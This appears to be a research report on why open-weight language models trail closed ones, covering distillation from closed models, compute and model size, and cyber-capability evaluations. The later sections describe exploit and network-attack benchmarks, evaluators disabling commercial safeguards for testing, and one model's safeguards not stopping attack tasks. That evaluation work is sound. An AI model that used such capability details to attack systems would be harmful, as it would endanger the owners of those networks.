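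R1 changed what training on another model's outputs could achieve, because its students learned from long reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects scores on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, for R1 and four students that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Sizes are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total.

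| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model comes closest to R1 on MATH, where it scores 13 points lower. It scores 38 points lower on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 51 points lower on the harder mathematics of AIME.

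Some of this contrast comes from the accuracy scale, because the larger models are already close to the maximum score on MATH. R1's odds of solving a problem are about 7 times the smallest student's on MATH and about 10 times on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options scores 25%, the ratio is about 12 after subtracting lucky guesses. So MATH still transfers best and science knowledge worst, but the ratios differ by less than a factor of two.

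The starting models matter too. DeepSeek built its two smallest students from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which would help them on MATH and AIME but much less on biology and chemistry. A student can learn a method from examples, but it can recall only the facts it has stored. The need to store facts would also explain why the 32-billion-parameter student scores 9 points below R1 on GPQA-Diamond, although it uses almost as many parameters per token.

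Allouah and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the disputed practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on text from three closed models and compared it with a model trained only on questions and answers.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Text from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
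| Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Text from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on worked reasoning raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by about 50 points. On MATH, it raised the score by 1 to 5 points over training on answers alone.

Neither figure cleanly measures transfer. The untrained model scored below 1% on grade-school arithmetic, probably because it was failing to answer in the expected form, and learning that form would account for part of the gain. The small gain on MATH does not mean that competition mathematics transfers badly, since DeepSeek's student of half that size reached 84%. DeepSeek had a better-suited starting model and a great deal of training material, whereas Allouah and colleagues limited each example to 2,048 tokens, which may be too short for hard problems.

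The same group tested whether a provider can make its text less useful for training student models while keeping it useful to customers. One defence makes the teacher avoid words that would help a student learn. On GSM8K, it lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and the student's score from 57% to 34%, but the student recovered to 52% when training gave more weight to the most useful examples. Another defence rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. In that method's public data set, rewriting had cut the median text from 240 words to 2, so customers would see almost none of the reasoning.

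Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for code in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*. They used token probabilities to teach a 2-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics prompts and 10,000 programming prompts, with three open-weight teachers in turn. The student started at about 26% on three mathematics benchmarks and 23% on three code benchmarks. The table gives its gain in points and the share of the gap to the teacher that it closed.

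| Teacher | Mathematics gain | Share of gap closed | Code gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5 | 48% | 7.2 | 18% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 20.9 | 57% | 12.8 | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 15.7 | 34% | 12.3 | 35% |

Mathematics transferred much better than code with two of the teachers, but the two domains transferred equally well with MiniMax's model, so mathematics does not always transfer better. Some of the mathematics problems came from contests in February 2026, after the training data of all three teachers ended, so contamination of the teachers cannot explain the gains on those problems.

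Training on a teacher's outputs can also damage a student's Python code, because indentation affects what a program does and models divide sequences of spaces into tokens differently. In one training run, the student copied the teacher's way of dividing the spaces and lost track of indentation, and the share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%. Wang and colleagues fixed this by leaving the positions of those spaces out of training.

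Three students trained on the teachers' text alone, which is closer to what a paid interface provides, gained 5 to 13 points in mathematics. In code, one gained 9 points, one gained 5 and one did slightly worse. For all three, the gains in both domains were smaller than in training that used the teachers' probabilities.

Training on a closed model's text outputs alone works better for repairing software in real projects, at least when the student model starts with a low score. The student model in SWE-smith gained more than 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after training on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful attempts.

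### What Anthropic reported

The most detailed account of distillation from a closed model is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |
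| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning on varied tasks, grading against rubrics, replacement answers to politically sensitive questions |

The three campaigns used several of the methods described above. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished responses. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says developers use such campaigns to collect good responses or to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

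MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are also less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it had used for R1, most of which its own model wrote. Claude is very unlikely to have supplied most of DeepSeek's training material, but a modest number of good grades might still matter, and DeepSeek may have used other closed models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation.

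Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to that model. Collecting data from a new closed model can therefore begin almost at once, so most of the lag must come from training, testing and releasing the student.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence, partly from data about the requests and partly from other companies that had seen the same users. It has not published those data. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic competes with all three and supports US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. It argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. Its claim that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models goes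 beyond its evidence, which shows how many requests were made but not how much the models trained on the responses improved.

The accusations widened in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic acted against seven Chinese developers in that time and attributed the largest campaign to operators linked to Alibaba.

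On 8 September, the US National Security Agency published an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, on distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

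### The dispute over Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in April. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released its K3 model, he accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

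Moonshot had rejected a related rumour the day before. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily and other media that K3 was not distilled from an existing model and that its gains came from original changes to its architecture. After the allegation, The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported China's reply that its AI industry had progressed independently.

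*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, which would make the interval about five weeks.

Either interval is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, so Fable's outputs cannot explain how Moonshot obtained its pretrained model. Five weeks could be enough to add new examples late in post-training, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model illustrates. The timing also has no bearing on Anthropic's February allegation that Moonshot had trained on earlier Claude models.

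Shen also reports objections from AI experts, who said that the officials had offered no evidence and that copyright does not cover a model's outputs. The legal objection has no bearing on whether distillation happened or whether it helped, but the lack of published evidence makes both harder to judge.

Each party has something to gain from its version. The US government is competing with China over AI, and the claim that Chinese companies copy American models supports further restrictions. Moonshot has customers who want an original product, and Just Security's article recommends that the Commerce Department restrict exports to Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Critics also point to closed developers' use of other people's work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train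 its models.

National Business Daily reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked K3's release for weakening the commercial returns on frontier models but conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. The concession is useful because it runs against his employer's interest, though distillation may still have contributed.

### How much distillation saves

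In an April essay, Epoch AI tentatively concludes from three sets of results that training on a stronger model's outputs could let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

Models distilled from R1 show the largest reductions in pretraining compute. They needed several times less on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH, than models that reach the same scores without distillation. Epoch AI warns against relying on either figure, because a reduction that varies so much between two benchmarks is probably a poor measure of general ability.

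Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's smaller models are the last piece of evidence. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But the small models do much worse on some other benchmarks, especially those that depend on recalling facts.

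The amounts of data look large enough to have a real effect. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and suggests that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion from Claude, which implies roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. If the other developers' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek a little over 1 billion. But 100 billion tokens is only 0.5% of a pretraining set of 20 trillion tokens, the size Huang used to illustrate Moonshot's training methods. Data on this scale could substantially improve post-training but cannot replace pretraining.

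Epoch AI also cites Nathan Lambert's objection that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many settings. Copying successful attempts gives a student model good starting habits, but it still has to learn through trial and error which of them work for it. The developer therefore still needs the tasks, the checks and the hardware to run them. Distillation complements reinforcement learning more than it replaces it, because raising the student's initial success rate makes reinforcement learning more productive.

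Most of the experiments also train students much weaker than their teachers, such as the SWE-smith student, which learned from Claude. K3 already scores close to the best closed models on several benchmarks, so it probably has less to learn from each example. Nobody has published an experiment on a student that strong.

No study cited here measures how many months distillation cuts from the lag. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign. Measuring it would require two versions of the same model, one trained with a closed model's outputs and one without. Only the developers could build both, and they have no reason to publish the result.

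Changes in access give a weak indirect test of how much distillation helps open models catch up. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February. In April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting and limiting distillation. The lag on Epoch AI's index did not obviously grow afterwards. Epoch AI's average was 4 months in May, and K3 was 4.4 months behind when it was released in July. Either the defences did not stop much distillation, as the September accusations imply, or distillation was not contributing much to the pace of catching up.

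### Did the targeted domains catch up fastest?

If distillation from closed models causes the differences between domains, open-weight models should be closest to closed models in the domains where their developers collected the most closed-model outputs. Anthropic's list of targeted capabilities can be roughly compared with the measured gaps.

| Capability | Who targeted it, according to Anthropic | How open-weight models compare |
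|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | MiniMax, Moonshot | K3 close or ahead on public tests; V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 far behind on PortBench |
| Tool use | MiniMax, Moonshot | K2 within 2 points of Claude Opus 4 on Tau²-Bench |
| General reasoning | DeepSeek | about level on school mathematics; V4 Pro far behind on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Computer use | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 passed 12.8% of desktop tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 22.6% |
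| Vision | Moonshot | about 7 months behind on furniture assembly |
| Office work | not on the list | K3's widest gap in Moonshot's own comparison |

Coding on public benchmarks, tool use and office work fit the prediction, but vision and computer use do not. MiniMax also fits, since it concentrated on agentic coding and matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified within a month. On CAISI's public tests, however, V4 Pro's gap in software was about twice its gap in science, although Anthropic does not list science among the targets.

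Labs with more exchanges do not reliably have stronger models either. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's models have led the open-weight rankings more recently. Anthropic did not name Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in June, in its February account, though the agencies did in September.

The comparison in the table has two weaknesses. Anthropic sees only requests to Claude, which is especially strong at coding, so a developer that wanted help with mathematics or science may have used GPT or Gemini instead. Developers also collect data in the domains they care about most, where they also build more training environments and run more reinforcement learning. Coding would therefore probably be among the first domains where open-weight models catch up even if Claude had refused every request.

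The two explanations would be easier to tell apart in domains where closed developers withhold answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggests this is one reason K3 did so much worse in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks.

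## Compute, model size and the spread of training methods

Open-weight models may also trail in some domains because those domains need more compute or larger models than open-weight developers can afford.

### The compute gap

Epoch AI estimates a roughly tenfold difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column is the product of the two before it.

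| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Companies spend most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody outside the company sees, rather than on the final training run that produces the released model. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and many ideas turn out not to work.

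A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it already knows which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but much of that share comes from an uncertain estimate for a video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The difference in spending has probably grown since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* puts Z.ai's entire research budget for the first half of 2026 at $317 million, up 34% on the year before. The totals are not directly comparable, because Anthropic also has to run its models for many customers, but Anthropic's spending is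 growing much faster. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 in June, three to six months behind the best closed models, so spending alone does not determine the lag.

### Why copying doesn't make up the difference

A method that saves compute narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute can out-invent those with more. OpenAI and Google produced most of the important methods, and they can test ideas at larger scale. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was one of them.

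Developers can copy a new method quickly. Seven months after Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to matching it, although outsiders knew only the outline of its design. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several developers likewise had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

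Epoch AI argues that copying the leaders' methods cannot offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders moved on. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for experiments, despite being able to copy. The leaders can also copy, and more easily, because open-weight developers publish their methods. Only distillation clearly favours the followers, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

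These figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) use a growth rate of about 4.1 times a year for frontier training compute and assume that better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times further each year. Together these raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and equally good algorithms, would reach any given level about 11 months after the leader. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, the delay falls to 6 months, and a factor of five cuts it to between 3 and 4 months.

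Most estimates of the overall lag fall between 3 and 8 months. The calculation agrees with them only loosely, because the tenfold figure describes company budgets, not training runs. But it does explain how a developer with so much less compute can be only months behind, since the frontier moves fast enough that a tenfold difference amounts to less than a year of progress.

### How much compute matters in each domain

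Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the effect of compute on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's odds of a correct answer to its training compute, release period and developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

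They repeated the analysis on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and methods mattered more there:

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute saved by methods the whole field shared, over the period | 7.5 times | 11 times |
| Efficiency of a model at the 90th percentile relative to one at the 10th | 41 times | 186 times |
| Share of the latest top model's performance due to compute | 88% | 73% |

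The second row compares models after adjusting for compute, date and developer, so it reflects choices such as training data and fine-tuning. A developer with little compute can therefore catch up more in competition mathematics than on a broad test. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers aimed their training at mathematics. They left out reasoning models. Their compute figures for large closed models are estimates made by outsiders, but compute remained the main driver when they excluded those closed models.

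### Rare facts need parameters

Developers keep finding ways to fit skills that apply to many problems, such as solving equations, into smaller models. But a model cannot work out the founding year of an obscure museum from anything else it knows, so it has to store the year. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calculates that picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits of information. Experiments suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so each such year takes up between two and five parameters however good the training is.

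Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number used per token, as expected if facts are spread across the whole model.

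Newer open-weight models recalled facts hardly better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, an earlier study found that the size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. At that pace, factual recall scores would have risen by 1.3 points a month.

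How often a fact appears in the training text also matters. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against library databases. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

In the mechanism Smith and colleagues propose, a model holds far more facts than it has independent directions in which to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and the model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the interference. With N directions, the interference is proportional to 1/√N, so a model with four times as many directions has half the interference and can recall facts with half the signal. Their data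 fit this account but would fit others too.

Small models therefore retain common facts, but only large ones also retain rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested this with 1,094 questions about obscure subjects, and counted recall as complete only when a model gave every verified answer. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters achieved complete recall on 5.5% of the questions on average, compared with 52.4% for the best model with more than a trillion parameters.

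GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Li's questions, Claude Fable 5 80.5% and GLM-5.2 72.2%. The gap was wider on the second most obscure level, where GPT-5.5 scored 69.5% with reasoning switched on and V4 Pro scored 46.4%. That level is somewhat unfair to open-weight models. Li filled it with questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 did not, so a model trained on similar data to Kimi would tend to fail them too. The scoring also puts cautious models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.8 scored only 61.9%, probably because it declines to answer when unsure more often than earlier Claude models.

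### How long a new method stays ahead

The lag in a domain also depends on how long ago its training method became known. A closed developer finds a method, releases a model that is far ahead, and other developers then work out how to reproduce it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, August 2026) divides the history of language models into three such cycles: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It uses different benchmarks for each era because older tests no longer distinguish between newer models.

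The composite score sets the agentic era's best result on each benchmark to 100, scales the other models' results to match, and averages the benchmarks with equal weight. Kimi K2.6's composite of 56.3 means it averaged 56.3% of the best results, not that it solved 56.3% of the tasks. The scaling gives harder tests more influence. A 10-point difference counts as 25 points on a test where the best model scores 40%, but as about 11 where the best scores 90%.

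| Era | Closed model to match | First open-weight model to match it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The early-scaling figure counts from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That conclusion depends on starting the agentic era with Opus 4.5, which they chose because experts consider it the first reliable agent. Measured against GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests, the catch-up time fell only from 8.5 months to 6. Three eras are also few data points for a trend.

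The comparison is better evidence of how fast methods spread than of how far open models are from the frontier. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Closed developers also finish their models well before releasing them. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, so OpenAI's head start was about seven months longer than the gap between release dates.

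Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the composite, but Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable for their daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic's software is better and partly because developers can imitate public benchmarks in training.

The method for training reasoning models has been public since DeepSeek described R1 in January 2025, so open-weight developers have had almost two years to apply it to mathematics. Methods for long agentic tasks are newer, and developers describe them in less detail.

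### Scores with a ceiling and scores without one

Even a developer that never catches up in compute can catch up on a percentage score. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose budget grows every year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays constant. The meek developer still improves, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Their starting point is an empirical formula for a model's average error in predicting text:

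L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7,

where C is the training compute. The error can never fall below 1.7, and halving the part above that floor takes almost 90 times more compute. The gap between the two developers' models first widens, then shrinks as the leader runs into diminishing returns.

Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes the same three researchers, generalise the result. If a measure rises with compute and has an upper limit, the gap between the developers eventually shrinks to zero. If it has no upper limit, the gap lasts or grows, unless the measure rises extraordinarily slowly. Chess has both kinds of measure. The best programs keep getting stronger relative to one another, but even a program on a cheap phone beats the world champion, so the win rate against humans no longer separates the best programs.

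In the worked example, both developers start with a model that succeeds on half of six-minute tasks. The leader doubles that task length every seven months, and the other developer, on a constant budget, advances 55% as fast.

| Years | Task length, leader | Task length, follower | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
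| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,324 hours | 18 hours | over 99% | 92% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap in success rates peaks at about 33 points and then falls to 7. Meanwhile, the leader's advantage in task length grows from 3-fold to more than 70-fold, and the lag grows from 11 months after two years to 32 months after six. A shrinking gap on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are fewer months behind.

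Open-weight developers do not have constant budgets, so they would fall behind more slowly than the example suggests. The formula describes models that learn to predict human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that are not in the text.

Leading models stay ahead for longer on long tasks because errors compound over many steps. A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a failure, while one that fails 0.1% has an even chance of completing 693. Yet on a test of single steps, the two would score 99% and 99.9%.

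### What to expect in each domain

Together, these arguments suggest that gaps will be small where a task needs few rare facts, the training method is old and scores have little room left to rise. Long tasks and obscure knowledge should have large gaps. The last column shows whether checkable rewards alone would lead us to expect the same.

| Domain | Expected gap | Measured gap | Same expectation from checkable rewards? |
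|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | small | about level | yes |
| Short software repairs | small | V4 Pro 7 points behind GPT-5.5 | yes |
| Porting whole programs | large | V4 Pro 34 points behind GPT-5.5 | no |
| Expert questions without tools | large | K3 10 points behind Fable 5 | no |
| Office work | large | K3's widest gap in Moonshot's comparison | yes |

Most rows don't help distinguish between the explanations. School mathematics has exact answers, plentiful practice problems and an older training method, and it needs few facts. Office work has none of these advantages. Program porting is more informative, because tests can score it exactly and open-weight models still do badly, but its private questions could account for part of that gap. ARC-AGI-2 fits poorly, because V4 Pro did badly on it even though the puzzles are short and need no rare facts.

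Most of K3's remaining gap on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from reasoning or the choice of training data rather than from model size. Expert questions do look like the clearest case for size, because K3 trails on the exam even though its questions have definite answers, and it trails by less when models can look things up. But K3 already has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Li estimates that Fable 5 knows as many facts as an open-weight model of about 3.5 trillion, with a range from 1.1 to 11 trillion. On Li's trend, the difference between 2.8 and 3.5 trillion parameters is worth only 1 or 2 points of recall. Size is a more plausible limit for open-weight models of a trillion parameters or fewer.

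## Cyber capabilities

Attacks on computer systems can take many steps, which should favour the leading developers. But a program can usually check exactly whether an attempt succeeded, which should help the developers that follow. Several organisations have separately measured how far open-weight models lag in this domain, because a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computers cannot be withdrawn once its weights are released.

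A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software misbehave, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. The most serious kind of exploit, a full exploit, lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. Some tests of cyber capabilities cover a single skill, such as finding a vulnerability or writing an exploit for a known one. Others, called cyber ranges, have the model attack a simulated network from beginning to end.

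### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI used 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

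At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

To test longer attacks, AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in cyber even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this network is therefore more than seven months, although AISI's headline figure for the two models is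 4 to 7 months.

AISI is less confident in its network results than in its short-task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a well-defended company network because it has no human defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

### CAISI's cyber benchmarks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month on two public benchmarks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to a full exploit. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden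 string of text.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | – | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI combined these results with those of two older benchmarks and found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about four months in cyber and six overall. Since the overall score includes cyber, GLM-5.2 was probably more than six months behind in the other domains taken together.

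### Hours of expert work

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured each model's cyber ability by its time horizon, which is how long experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and gave the models two million tokens per task. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached horizons of about three hours. The longest horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

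The study summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GLM-5 trails the best closed models by 5.7 months. The length of tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

AISI also assigns expert completion times to its short tasks, but warns that these times only roughly predict whether a model will succeed. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

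### Kimi K3 in July

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a week after its release, before its weights were available. They ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which block many cyber requests in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
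|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits on 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 runs | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. CAISI's estimate of K3's general cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

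The July reports give two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint test. Different scoring probably explains the gap, since CAISI wrote its own version of the benchmark. The official rules credit a model with every milestone it reaches in any of three runs, which raises the score of a model whose results vary between runs. The scores for the best closed models differ partly because CAISI's assessment stopped at Mythos Preview, and stronger closed models were available by the end of July.

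### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The developer's own scores appear on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
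| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved of 869 in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

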